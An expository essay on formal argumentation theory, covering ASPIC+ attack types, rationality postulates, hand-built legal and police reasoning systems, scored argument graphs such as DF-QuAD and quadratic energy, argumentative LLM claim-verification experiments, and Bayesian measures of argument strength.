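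One argument can attack another in three ways. It *undermines* the other argument by contradicting one of its ordinary premises. It *rebuts* it by contradicting a final or intermediate conclusion drawn with a defeasible rule. It *undercuts* it by showing that one of its defeasible rules does not apply in the case at hand. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, illustrate the last two with the argument that an object is red because John says it looks red. If Suzy says it looks blue, that rebuts the argument. If a red light is shining on the object, that undercuts the argument, because looking red is then no longer a reason to think the object is red. The light is not itself evidence that the object is some other colour.

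These definitions change the graph of the alcohol dispute. B, about sick quitters, undercuts A because it attacks the step from "moderate drinkers have less heart disease" to "drinking protects the heart". D, the genetic studies, rebuts A by reaching the opposite conclusion. A therefore also contradicts D, so unless one is stronger, there should be an arrow from A to D, which the original graph lacked.

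The disputed arrow from D to E now depends on how the modeller writes D. If D goes straight from the genetic data to "no protection" by a defeasible rule, then E, the argument that the genes may affect the heart by other routes, undercuts this rule, and D does not attack E back. If the arrows among A, B and C also stay as they were, protection is accepted, as in the earlier version with only the arrow from E to D. If D instead includes the ordinary premise P, "these genes affect the heart only through drinking", then P and E attack each other because they are contradictory, and E also attacks D because D relies on P. The grounded extension is then only {C}, and there are three preferred extensions: {A, C, E}, {C, D, P} and {A, C, P}. The original graph did not allow the last of these, which is the position of someone who accepts the assumption behind the genetic studies but still trusts the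 cohort studies more.

So the modeller still has to make a choice when the structure of arguments is modelled. But a cardiologist can say whether the genetic studies assume P, while it is hard to know what evidence would settle whether an arrow belongs between two boxes.

### Which attacks succeed

ASPIC+ uses preferences to decide which attacks become arrows in the final graph. An undercutting attack always succeeds, because it states an exception to the rule. A rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless the attacker is weaker than the subargument it contradicts. The modeller can derive an argument's strength from a ranking of the defeasible rules. The "last link" method compares only the last defeasible rules each argument uses, while the "weakest link" method takes all of them into account.

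Prakken objects to systems that attach preferences to whole arguments without modelling their inner structure. Suppose a questionnaire lists Smith as a lifetime abstainer, and a doctor infers that Smith has no liver damage from alcohol. The step from the questionnaire to lifetime abstinence is weak, but the step from abstinence to the absence of such damage is very strong. Smith's medical records include a note about drinking at university, a moderately strong reason to think Smith is not a lifetime abstainer.

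By the last-link method, the argument from the records is stronger than the argument for abstinence but weaker than the longer argument about the liver. A system that compares whole arguments would therefore let the records defeat the claim of abstinence but not the conclusion drawn from it. It would accept both that Smith used to drink and that Smith's liver is fine because Smith never drank. ASPIC+ avoids this by comparing arguments at the point where they conflict, so the records defeat the claim of abstinence and every argument that relies on it.

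### The married bachelor

Structured systems can also go badly wrong. The standard example comes from Caminada and Amgoud, and Caminada later worked through a version of it in full. John wears a ring, and people who wear rings are usually married. John is also a regular at nightclubs, and such people are usually bachelors. By definition, a married person has a spouse and a bachelor does not. The two "usually" rules are defeasible and the two definitions are strict, which gives six arguments:

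- **J1**: John wears a ring.
- **J2**: John is a regular at nightclubs.
- **J3**: J1 ⇒ John is married.
- **J4**: J2 ⇒ John is a bachelor.
- **J5**: J3 → John has a spouse.
- **J6**: J4 → John does not have a spouse.

The system has no rule that "married" and "bachelor" exclude each other, so J3 and J4 do not attack each other. The contradiction appears only between J5 and J6. The outcome depends on how the system defines rebuttal.

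Under *unrestricted* rebuttal, an argument can attack any conclusion that relies on a defeasible rule at any step. J5 and J6 then attack each other and neither enters the grounded extension, which is {J1, J2, J3, J4}. The system accepts that John is married and that he is a bachelor, but accepts neither conclusion about whether he has a spouse. Under *restricted* rebuttal, which ASPIC+ uses, an argument can attack a conclusion only if the last rule leading to it is defeasible, on the grounds that someone who disputes a valid deduction should dispute what it was deduced from. J5 and J6 both end in strict rules, so there are no attacks and the system accepts all six arguments.

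Dung's semantics worked as intended in both cases. The grounded extension contains no arguments that attack each other, but the graph did not record the conflict as an attack. Caminada and Amgoud therefore proposed conditions, which they called rationality postulates, on the accepted conclusions. Let S be a set of accepted conclusions, and let Cl(S) be S together with everything that follows from it by strict rules.

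- **Direct consistency**: S does not contain both a statement and its negation.
- **Closure**: Cl(S) = S, so S already contains whatever strictly follows from it.
- **Indirect consistency**: Cl(S) does not contain both a statement and its negation.

A set that satisfies the first two conditions automatically satisfies the third. The three versions of John's case compare as follows.

| Construction | Conclusions under grounded semantics | Directly consistent | Closed | Indirectly consistent |
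|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted rebuttal | ring, nightclubs, married, bachelor | yes | no | no |
| Restricted rebuttal | all of these, plus spouse and no spouse | no | yes | no |
| Restricted rebuttal with reversed strict rules | ring, nightclubs | yes | yes | yes |

The last row shows the repair. If every married person has a spouse, then anyone without a spouse is not married, and if no bachelor has a spouse, then anyone with a spouse is not a bachelor. Logicians call these reversed rules contrapositives. Adding them gives two more arguments:

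- **J7**: J5 → John is not a bachelor.
- **J8**: J6 → John is not married.

J7 attacks J4 and everything built on it, and J8 does the same to J3. The grounded extension shrinks to {J1, J2}, and there are two preferred extensions, one in which John is married and has a spouse and another in which he is a bachelor and has none. If the modeller ranks the rule about rings above the rule about nightclubs, J8 is too weak to defeat J3, and the grounded extension contains the whole case for John being married.

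Caminada and Amgoud found violations of the postulates in four published systems, including the original ASPIC system and one that Prakken had designed with Giovanni Sartor. Earlier researchers had tried to avoid such results by adjusting the definition of defeat, but this did not solve the problem in general. Dung and Thang (2014), in *Closure and Consistency In Logic-Associated Argumentation*, confirm that systems like ASPIC satisfy closure and consistency if their strict rules include the contrapositive of each rule.

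A defender of simple graphs could handle John's case by drawing arrows between "married" and "bachelor", but this approach fails for Caminada's budget. Suppose there is a good argument for buying each of X, Y and Z, and the money will cover any two of them but not all three. If the graph contains only these three arguments and no arrows, it allows all three purchases. An arrow between any two of them rules out a pair that the budget allows. No arrangement of arrows gives the right answer, because each arrow relates only two arguments.

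ASPIC+ uses the strict rule "X and Y, so not Z" and its two contrapositives to build three further arguments, each combining two purchases to rule out the third. This gives three preferred extensions, each containing two of the purchases. Many contested questions have this form, since people can find each of several claims plausible until someone notices they can't all be true.

### The dangers of drawing the graph directly

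Prakken and de Winter (2018) warn in *Abstraction in Argumentation* that researchers who ignore the inner structure of arguments may translate an example straight into a graph, get a strange result and blame the theory. In an example from the literature, some friends plan a hike they will cancel only if it rains. The morning is cloudy, and one of them argues that clouds are a sign of rain. Another replies that the clouds are early mist and the day will be sunny. A third says the clouds are not mist but won't grow, so it will stay dry.

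Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex modelled the friends' discussion of the hike as a chain in which each argument attacks the one before it. The third friend's argument attacks the second's, which defended the hike, so the third friend counts as an opponent of the hike despite arguing that it can go ahead. They concluded that Dung's graphs cannot represent support and added a separate support relation, which made the hike sceptically accepted. Prakken and de Winter rebuilt the example in ASPIC+ and found no need for a separate support relation. The friends disagree about whether the day will be rainy, sunny, or cloudy and dry, so the attacks belong between those claims. Some preferred extensions then support the hike and others oppose it, which seems right when nobody has settled what the weather will be.

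The theory can also carry a hidden assumption. Some researchers have proposed that an argument is better justified if it has more defenders. Prakken and de Winter point out that one argument's only defender might be a mathematical proof, which nobody can attack, while another's two defenders might be guesses. Counting defenders makes sense only if they are all equally open to attack, and a bare graph does not show whether they are.

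They also warn against generalising from one setting to all others. The same proposal cited experiments in which people read that a car's battery was dead, so the car would stop. People then read the objection that someone had changed the battery that day, and the reply that the garage was closed. They ended up less confident in the conclusion than they had been at the start. But the objection may simply have made them think of other possible flaws in the argument. If they had begun with a full account of how batteries fail, learning that nobody had changed this one might have made them more confident.

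Prakken and de Winter still accept abstract graphs. ASPIC+ itself produces an ordinary AF, which is then evaluated with Dung's rules. They object to ignoring information that is nearly always available, since nobody could recognise something as an argument without knowing its content.

The case for abstraction is that it shows what different systems have in common. ASPIC+ can reproduce several rival systems as special cases, and because each of them produces an AF, a theorem about AFs applies to all of them. Brewka, Polberg and Woltran (2014), in *Generalizations of Dung Frameworks and Their Role in Formal Argumentation*, add that a separate evaluation step lets people change the language for writing arguments without redesigning the rest. They concede that building the graph is the crucial step for getting consistent results, but they think languages as rich as ASPIC+ make this step so complicated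 that it can be hard to see whether it "does the right thing". John's case supports both sides, because the fault lay in the construction and experts in construction had missed it in their own systems.

Verdicts can be quick to compute even with the extra structure. A few rules can combine into many arguments, but *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2024) shows how to work directly with the defeasible parts instead of listing every argument. With last-link preferences, deciding grounded acceptance takes polynomial time.

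### Systems for police reports and court cases

The Dutch police have used structured argumentation since September 2019 to help people report online trade fraud. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Smart Choice Guide to Online Trading Fraud* describes a system that looks to the user like a web form. It extracts basic facts from the person's account, such as whether they paid, and asks the person to confirm them. It then applies legal rules to check whether it has enough information to tell if fraud could be involved. If not, it asks another question, and it can explain which rules led to that question and why another one is unnecessary. At the end it advises the person to file the report or to try something else, such as a legal help desk.

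The police developed the system with Utrecht University, and according to the register it needs far less hardware than a large language model. People can ignore its advice, and the police process every report filed, whatever the system concluded. Its long use shows that such a tool is practical for a narrow, well-defined question. The register has no figures on how often the advice is right.

*Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) models Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial. The model is an abstract dialectical framework, a generalisation of Dung's graphs in which each node has its own condition for acceptance. The verdict depends on a handful of issues, which depend on factors, which in turn depend on a lawyer's answers to questions. For example, the program accepts that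 a trial was fair and public only if six conditions hold, including a reasonable length, an impartial tribunal and equality between the parties.

The team tested the program on 30 new cases, half of them violations, and it matched the court's decision in 29. They report an accuracy of 97% across these and ten cases from an earlier test. They compare this with a machine-learning system by Aletras and colleagues, which reached 84% on 80 Article 6 cases. The program's one error was easy to trace. In *Karanović v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, someone had wrongly entered a single factor, about whether the government had caused unreasonable delays. With the right entry, the program would have given the right verdict.

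The comparison makes the hand-built model look better than it is, though. Its builders read the published judgments and entered the factors themselves, so the program began with facts that the court had already settled. Some of its questions also nearly ask for the verdict, such as whether the trial took place in a reasonable time or whether the government was objectively impartial. A lawyer who answers them has already decided most of what was contested. The program's default is "no violation", and it got all 15 non-violation cases right because nobody had entered anything that pointed to a violation. The sample is also small. A standard 95% confidence interval for 29 correct answers out of 30 runs from about 83% to almost 100%, which includes the rival system's score.

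Predicting decisions before the court makes them is a harder test. Others have applied JURI Says, a machine-learning system, to new cases as the court decides them, and Collenette and colleagues report that its overall accuracy is only 59.1%. Their own model has not been tested this way. It is easier to update when the law changes, because its builders can edit only the affected node, whereas a learned system needs retraining on new cases that may not exist yet.

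A second tool from the same project advises on whether an application would be admitted by the court, which rejects about 90% of applications as inadmissible. Almost all of the 14 lawyers who completed a survey found the tool useful. One would have preferred a checklist of a page or two, and much of the program does work like a checklist.

### What hand-built rules cost

People have to write the rules and then enter the facts of every case. Collenette and colleagues reduced the work of writing the rules by using the court's own published guides, with advice from an expert on the court. But the user still had to enter 30 factors for one sample case, and the team accepts that their approach processes each case more slowly than machine learning does.

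This effort is reasonable for a court that hears thousands of similar cases under the same article, or for a police force that receives many similar reports, but it is much harder to justify for a dispute that comes up once. Nobody has published an official guide to when a cohort study outweighs a genetic one, and a team that spent months writing such rules for alcohol would have to start again for the next question. People tend to want help most with disputes in which nobody agrees on the rules.

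A language model could do the writing instead. Collenette and colleagues hoped to use machine learning to identify the factors in a case, while keeping their hand-built model for the reasoning. LLM-ASPIC+, presented at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) in 2025, goes further by having a language model extract the rules themselves, so that ASPIC+ can evaluate the arguments that follow from them. If the model extracts the rules correctly, this could remove the main obstacle to using structured argumentation on new subjects.

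Small extraction errors can do a lot of damage. Suppose a model drops the word "usually" from "people who wear rings are usually married" and records a strict rule. John's ring is a fact, so it now follows strictly that he is married, and no argument about nightclubs, or even a signed statement from John that he is single, can attack that conclusion. The accepted conclusions are still closed and consistent, so checking the postulates does not reveal the error. A person who reads the list of rules can find the mistake and fix it by changing one arrow, but only if they think to check a rule that looks almost right.

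## The view that arguments need degrees of strength, which language models can supply

In Dung's graphs, an unanswered objection defeats its target completely, however weak the objection is. ASPIC+ lets a modeller rank arguments, but the ranking only determines which attacks succeed, and a successful attack still defeats its target completely. Francesca Toni, Antonio Rago, Nico Potyka and their colleagues want an argument's effect to depend on its strength. Two cardiologists may agree that people who quit drinking because of illness distort the comparison between drinkers and abstainers, and disagree only about how much. To represent that disagreement, a graph needs a number for the strength of each argument and a verdict that changes more for a strong argument than for a weak one.

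The approach grew out of engineering design. *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* (Rago, Toni and colleagues, 2016) presented an algorithm for "wicked" decisions, in which knowledge is incomplete or conflicting and the people involved disagree. One example was how to control the ventilation in a dining room. The algorithm scored two options using a graph of the arguments for and against each, with replies to some of those arguments. The scores were easy to calculate, but a person had to write every argument in the graph.

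Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, argue that formal argumentation has always needed hand-crafted input, while language models produce text easily but reason in ways that are hard to check. They propose having a language model write the arguments and an algorithm compute the verdict. Each argument links to the text it came from, and the algorithm recomputes everything when a user changes the graph of arguments. If the system recommends a drug because it treats the patient's condition, a doctor can add that this patient has a contraindication, and the recommendation may change. Developers would no longer have to write rules for each new subject, as the builders of the police and court systems did.

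### Scores before and after the argument

These researchers work with quantitative bipolar argumentation frameworks (QBAFs). A QBAF has four parts:

- a finite set of arguments, which includes the claim in dispute;
- an attack relation, the set of pairs (X, Y) in which X counts against Y;
- a support relation, the set of pairs (X, Y) in which X counts in favour of Y;
- a function τ that gives each argument a base score from 0 to 1.

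No argument may both attack and support the same argument. The base score, from 0 to 1, is how strong an argument seems by itself. A gradual semantics is a rule σ that gives each argument a final strength, also from 0 to 1, after taking into account the arguments that attack or support it. There is a separate dispute about what these numbers measure and whether probabilities would work better.

Rago and colleagues named their rule DF-QuAD, for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines the final strengths of an argument's attackers into a single force, and does the same for its supporters:

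*F*(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

If there are no attackers or no supporters, the force on that side is 0. Two attackers of strength 0.5 have a combined force of 0.75, and no number of attackers can have a force above 1. The rule then compares the two sides. If v₀ is the argument's base score, vₐ the attacking force and vₛ the supporting force, the final strength is:

- v₀, if vₐ = vₛ
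- v₀ − v₀(vₐ − vₛ), if vₐ > vₛ
- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(vₛ − vₐ), if vₛ > vₐ

An argument's score moves from its base score towards 1 if its supporters are stronger than its attackers, and towards 0 if they are weaker. The difference in strength between the two sides is the fraction of the remaining distance that the score moves. The calculation starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their base scores, and works up to the claim.

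To illustrate with invented scores, suppose the claim that moderate drinking protects the heart has a neutral base score of 0.5. The cohort studies support it with strength 0.85, and the genetic studies attack it with strength 0.70. The support is stronger by 0.15, so the claim's final score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. If any score above 0.5 counts as true, the verdict is "true".

Suppose someone now objects, with a strength of 0.5, that the abstainers in the cohort studies include sick quitters. This objection attacks the supporting argument, whose strength falls to 0.85 − 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425. The attacking side is now stronger by 0.275, so the claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.275 = 0.3625. The verdict is "false", although the supporting argument has lost only half its strength.

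### How the scores change the logic of an objection

DF-QuAD includes a version of Dung's theory as a special case. Rago and colleagues report that if there are no supports and every base score is 1, the arguments in the grounded extension end with a score of 1 and all others end with 0. In the version of the alcohol graph where E attacks D but D does not attack E, A, C and E get 1 and B and D get 0, as before.

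Lower starting scores give less familiar results. Suppose all five arguments in that graph start at 0.6. C attacks B, the objection about sick quitters, and reduces it to 0.24. E does the same to D, the genetic studies. In Dung's theory both objections would be defeated and A, the case for protection, would be fully restored. Here the objections still have a combined strength of 0.42, which reduces A from 0.6 to about 0.35. A claim can therefore end well below its starting score even when it has a good answer to every objection. This seems right if the answers are only fairly convincing, but it also means that an opponent can weaken a claim by raising many objections that each have a decent reply.

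The advantage of scored graphs over Dung's is clearest with G, the argument that many self-described lifetime abstainers are former drinkers. Adding G to the original graph ruled A out, a much larger change than the one in the medical data. Adding G to the scored graph with a strength of 0.4 weakens C, so B recovers to 0.38 and A falls from 0.35 to 0.28. This result is closer to what a cardiologist would conclude from the same data.

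Rago and colleagues also designed DF-QuAD to make scores change gradually. Under an older rule, QuAD, a very weak objection could cause a large drop. In their example, the option of letting users control the dining-room ventilation scored 0.950 because of an argument about user satisfaction. When they added the objection that careless users could cause losses, the score fell to 0.675 under QuAD but only to 0.850 under DF-QuAD.

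Those figures fit a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.9 and an attacker at only 0.2. When an option had both supporters and attackers, QuAD averaged the option's score with only the supporters, here 0.95, and its score with only the attackers, here 0.40. Even an attacker with almost no strength would have pulled the option down from 0.95 to about 0.725. Rago and colleagues thought such a drop disproportionate in engineering design, but said it might suit other settings, such as online democracy.

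### The quadratic energy model

DF-QuAD has its own weakness, which Potyka calls saturation in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (2018). Once one attacker has a strength of 1, the attacking force is 1 and further attackers make no difference. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has one supporter at 1 and ten attackers at 0.9. The supporting force is 1 and the attacking force is almost exactly 1, so the ten attackers only offset the single supporter and the claim stays at about 0.5.

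Potyka's alternative, the quadratic energy model, adds the strengths up. The energy at an argument is the total strength of its supporters minus the total strength of its attackers:

*E* = (sum of supporters' strengths) − (sum of attackers' strengths)

A second function turns the energy into an impact between 0 and 1:

*h*(x) = max{x, 0}² / (1 + max{x, 0}²)

The final strength is then:

σ = τ + (1 − τ)·*h*(*E*) − τ·*h*(−*E*)

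At most one of the last two terms is above zero, depending on which side is stronger. For the claim with ten attackers, *E* = 1 − 9 = −8 and *h*(8) is about 0.985, so the claim's strength falls below 0.01.

Because *h* squares the energy, a small lead has very little effect. It takes many arguments to push a claim's strength close to 0 or 1. A single attacker at full strength only halves an argument's base score, whereas under DF-QuAD it reduces the argument's strength to 0. The two rules therefore give quite different results for the drinking example.

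| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim before the objection | 0.575 | 0.511 |
| Supporter after the objection | 0.425 | 0.680 |
| Claim after the objection | 0.3625 | 0.4998 |

Both rules change the verdict from "true" to "false", but the change is tiny under quadratic energy. If the genetic studies had scored 0.66 instead of 0.70, DF-QuAD would still have given "false" after the objection, but quadratic energy would have given "true". Researchers still use both rules. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) uses DF-QuAD in its main experiments, and *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) defines both.

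Potyka also designed the model to cope with loops. If two arguments attack each other, a calculation that works upwards from unattacked arguments has nowhere to start. Potyka instead lets all the strengths change at once over an imaginary stretch of time. Each argument starts at its base score, and its strength s then changes at the rate

ds/dt = τ − s + (1 − τ)·*h*(*E*) − τ·*h*(−*E*)

Potyka compares the influences on an argument's strength to three forces. Attackers push the strength towards 0, supporters push it towards 1, and something like gravity pulls it back to the base score. The final strengths are the values at which the forces balance.

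In the original alcohol graph, the genetic studies (D) and the objection to their method (E) attack each other, and the grounded extension leaves both undecided. If each has a base score of 0.5, the quadratic energy model lowers both to about 0.42. If the genetic studies start at 0.7 and the objection at 0.4, they settle at about 0.65 and 0.28, so the better-supported argument ends up stronger but does not eliminate the other.

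By 2018, nobody had proved that the strengths always settle. Potyka explains that they do if each loop contains only attacks or only supports, but that loops mixing the two can make the strengths rise and fall for a while. Potyka had found no graph in which this continued forever, and in experiments the strengths settled quickly in graphs with thousands of arguments.

### Having a language model write and score the arguments

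Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, combined these rules with language models. Toni and Rago were among the co-authors. In an argumentative LLM, or ArgLLM, a claim goes through four steps:

1. **Generation.** The language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. The prompt lets it decline if it has no convincing argument to give. At depth 1 the graph stops there, with three nodes. At depth 2 the model also writes an argument for and an argument against each of those two, which makes seven.
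2. **Scoring.** In a separate prompt, the model sees one argument and the statement it bears on. It gives a percentage for how compelling the argument is, taking into account both its relevance and its truth. The claim itself gets either a neutral 0.5 or a score from the model.
3. **Calculation.** DF-QuAD computes the final strengths, ending with the claim.
4. **Threshold.** The system labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5, and otherwise false.

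The language model has no part in the last two steps, so anyone with the graph and the scores can reproduce the verdict by hand. Freedman and colleagues contrast this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Nothing guarantees that those written steps determined the answer, though they may look like an explanation. In an ArgLLM the graph does determine the answer, so it faithfully explains how the scores led to the verdict, but it does not explain the scores themselves. A user can see that an argument got 0.85, but not why it didn't get 0.6. How far to trust such scores depends on the language model, and the algorithm cannot determine it.

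The claim's starting score strongly affects the result. Freedman and colleagues give an example with a supporter at 0.85 and an attacker at 0.70, as in the drinking example, but their claim ends at 0.75 instead of 0.575, so it must have started at about 0.71. The more confident the model is at the start, the harder it is for the arguments to change the verdict. A claim that starts at 0.8 becomes "false" only if the attacking side leads by at least 0.375.

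### An early test of accuracy

Freedman and colleagues tested ArgLLMs on three sets of true and false claims made from existing collections of questions, using 500 claims from each set. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim draws on medical board exams. They used seven main language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o mini, and also ran the larger GPT-4o on MedClaim.

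They tried four versions of the method, with graphs of depth 1 or 2 and with the claim's score starting at 0.5 or at the value the model gave it. They compared these with three simpler methods: asking the model whether the claim was true, asking for its confidence as a percentage, and chain-of-thought prompting. The table gives the accuracy of the OpenAI models from 2024, with ArgLLMs at depth 1.

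| | Direct question | Confidence | Chain of thought | ArgLLM, claim scored by model | ArgLLM, claim at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, TruthfulClaim | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o mini, StrategyClaim | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, MedClaim | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain of thought. This is fair for the OpenAI models in the table, using the version in which the model scores the claim. With GPT-4o mini, that version scored 0.81 on TruthfulClaim, compared with 0.79 for chain of thought. With GPT-4o, it scored 0.83 on MedClaim, compared with 0.85 for direct questioning. Each gap is about ten claims out of 500, and the margin of error on a single score is about 3.5 points either way. But across all 22 combinations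 of model and dataset, chain of thought did better than this version in 17 and worse in four, with an average lead of about two points.

A comparison with the "confidence" column is more revealing, because that method uses nearly the same prompt that gives the claim its base score. The ArgLLM differs only in that it also writes arguments and counts them, which raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points across the 22 combinations. When the claim's base score was set to 0.5, so that the arguments alone decided the verdict, GPT-4o's accuracy on MedClaim fell to 0.74. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the base score the model gave the claim, which is the only score in the graph that can decide the verdict without any argument.

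Replies to the arguments also made little difference. Moving from depth 1 to depth 2 raised average accuracy by about one point when the claim started at 0.5, and slightly lowered it when the model scored the claim. The choice of rule did not matter much either. Freedman and colleagues repeated the tests with quadratic energy and got similar, marginally worse results. The wording of the prompts mattered more. In a pilot with two smaller models, the average accuracy of ArgLLMs ranged from 59% to 68% across prompts when the model scored the claim, and from 57% to 64% when the claim started at 0.5.

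The experiment is quite a weak test of whether arguments improve judgement. The models were far less capable than current ones, and each argument was only about a sentence long, written without outside evidence. A model that has learned a misconception can easily write a confident argument for it and then give that argument a high score. The experiment does show that a verdict can be computed and checkable with little loss of accuracy, provided that the calculation includes the model's own assessment of the claim.

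### What a user can change

Freedman and colleagues put more weight on contestability than on accuracy, and proved two results about it. Both depend on whether an argument is ultimately for the claim (pro) or against it (con). An argument is pro if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and con if the number is odd. For example, an objection to an attacker is pro because its path contains two attacks.

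- **Base score contestability:** raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the base score of a con argument never raises it.
- **Argument relation contestability:** adding a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a con argument never raises it.

The proof that DF-QuAD has both properties traces the change up the path. If an argument gets stronger, whatever it supports gets stronger or stays the same, and whatever it attacks gets weaker or stays the same. Each attack on the path reverses the direction of the change, so an even number of attacks leaves the direction unchanged. The second property follows from the first, because adding an argument has the same effect as raising its score from 0.

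In one example, the language model Mixtral wrongly labelled a claim false. A user noticed that the argument against the claim contained a fallacy and lowered that argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed the label to true. With an ordinary chatbot, the user could only point out the fallacy, with no guarantee that the label would change.

The proof guarantees the direction of a change but not its size. A supporter that "never lowers" a claim's strength may have no effect on it, as when the claim already has another supporter at full strength. Quadratic energy satisfies a stricter version, in which the claim's strength has to change except in extreme cases, such as when it is already 0 or 1. The change may still be too small to alter the label. In the drinking example, the objection about sick quitters changes the verdict under DF-QuAD only if its strength is above about 0.18, though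 a user can work out this threshold in advance.

The guarantee also holds when the correction is wrong, a danger Rago and colleagues recognized in 2016. They showed that a user could work backwards from a desired ranking to the scores that would produce it. In the ventilation example, the two options tied if the objection about careless users had a score of 0.05. The researchers considered working backwards useful for finding what a decision depended on, but undesirable where people might manipulate the result.

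The proof covers only graphs shaped like trees, in which each argument has exactly one path to the claim. It also assumes that the rest of the graph stays the same, which a user cannot count on if a language model rewrites the arguments after each complaint. Correcting one graph also has no effect on the next, so a user may have to reject the same bad argument each time.

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public website where people can try this. A user enters a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and gets a graph with a slider for each argument's score and buttons for adding supporting and attacking arguments. The user can also upload documents as evidence, or type new information into a chat window and let the language model place it in the graph. The chat option is convenient but weakens the guarantee, since the model may attach a point to the wrong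 argument and so turn a pro into a con.

The site limits graphs to two layers of arguments to avoid overwhelming people. Each argument can have up to four supporters and four attackers, so the largest graph has 8 arguments in the first layer and 64 in the second. Checking every score in a graph that size would take a person a long time.

### Building the graph from retrieved passages

An ArgLLM's arguments normally come from the language model's own memory. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) takes them from a collection of documents instead. The system retrieves the five or ten passages most relevant to a claim and treats each one as an argument. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system discards the irrelevant ones. The language model then processes the remaining passages together and lists the pairs that support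 or contradict each other.

ArgRAG gives the claim and every passage a base score of 0.5 instead of asking the language model for scores, so differences in strength come entirely from the pattern of attacks and supports. Zhu and colleagues also tried using the search engine's relevance scores as base scores, but accuracy was lower, possibly because a passage can be highly relevant to a claim and still be wrong about it.

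In ArgRAG, two passages that contradict each other attack each other, and two that agree support each other, so its graphs contain many loops. Han and colleagues avoided loops by letting only the more credible passage attack. Zhu and colleagues compute the strengths with quadratic energy, which they chose because it satisfies almost all the formal properties they consider, although DF-QuAD gave similar accuracy. The system starts every strength at 0.5, updates them all in small steps until they almost stop changing, and then labels the claim true if its strength is at least 0.5. If every passage was irrelevant, the system uses the language model's own answer.

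Zhu and colleagues give an example with three passages, two for the claim and one against. The system at first accepts the claim. A user who knows the underlying studies then lowers one supporting passage's score to 0.1 and raises the opposing passage's score to 0.9. The strengths of the three passages settle at 0.09, 0.5 and 0.89, and the claim's strength drops to 0.46, so the system now rejects it.

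This correction works as the user would expect, but the proof for ArgLLMs does not cover it, because a passage in ArgRAG can affect the claim by several paths. For instance, it may support the claim directly and also contradict another passage that supports it. Zhu and colleagues instead cite properties of quadratic energy that concern one argument and its immediate neighbours. One such property is that an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out.

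Loops of support create a further problem. Under quadratic energy, if two passages support each other and have no other neighbours, their scores rise from 0.5 to about 0.65. This is reasonable if they come from independent studies, but if one website copied its passage from the other, the same evidence is counted twice and each passage raises the other's score. A user could fix this by setting the copy's score to 0, but would first have to notice that it was a copy.

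ArgRAG and ArgLLMs also must label every claim true or false, even when the evidence is evenly balanced. If one passage supports a claim, another contradicts it and the two are otherwise equal, the claim's score stays at exactly 0.5. ArgRAG labels the claim true because its threshold is "at least 0.5", whereas an ArgLLM with the same score would label it false. Dung's grounded semantics would leave such a claim undecided.

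## The view that probabilities should do the weighing

In the drinking example, the scoring rule DF-QuAD gave the claim that moderate drinking protects the heart a strength of 0.575, before anyone mentioned sick quitters. It is hard to say what that number means, because it is not a 57.5% chance that the claim is true, and no discovery about alcohol could show that it should have been 0.65 instead. Bayesians think a system for weighing arguments should produce probabilities. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, which a person revises using Bayes' theorem when they get new evidence.

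Unlike strengths, probabilities can fail a test of calibration. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred claims a 70% chance, about seventy of them should turn out true, and if only fifty do, the forecaster is poorly calibrated. If only half the claims with a final strength of 0.7 turned out true, a defender of DF-QuAD could reply that nobody claimed strengths would match frequencies.

### How far an argument should move a belief

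The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, distinguish how convinced someone is after hearing an argument from how much the argument changed their mind. They measure the change, which they call the argument's force, with the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

By Bayes' theorem, a person should multiply their odds on the claim by this ratio:

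odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

Suppose a cardiologist starts with even odds that moderate drinking protects the heart. The cardiologist judges the cohort studies' results four times as likely if it does as if it doesn't, and the genetic results three times as likely if it doesn't. If the two kinds of study don't share errors, the odds become 1 × 4 × 1/3, or 4 to 3, a probability of 4/7, about 0.57. It is a coincidence that this is almost the same as DF-QuAD's 0.575. If the cardiologist gives many claims a probability of 0.57 and far fewer than 57% of them turn out true, the cardiologist is judging such claims too likely.

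A more doubtful colleague might start at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The same evidence brings the colleague to 1 to 3, or 25%. The two doctors still disagree about drinking, but they agree about how strong the evidence is. Hahn and Oaksford think conclusions should depend on starting beliefs to this extent. With enough good data, people who start with different beliefs converge, unless someone started at 0% or 100%, which no evidence can change.

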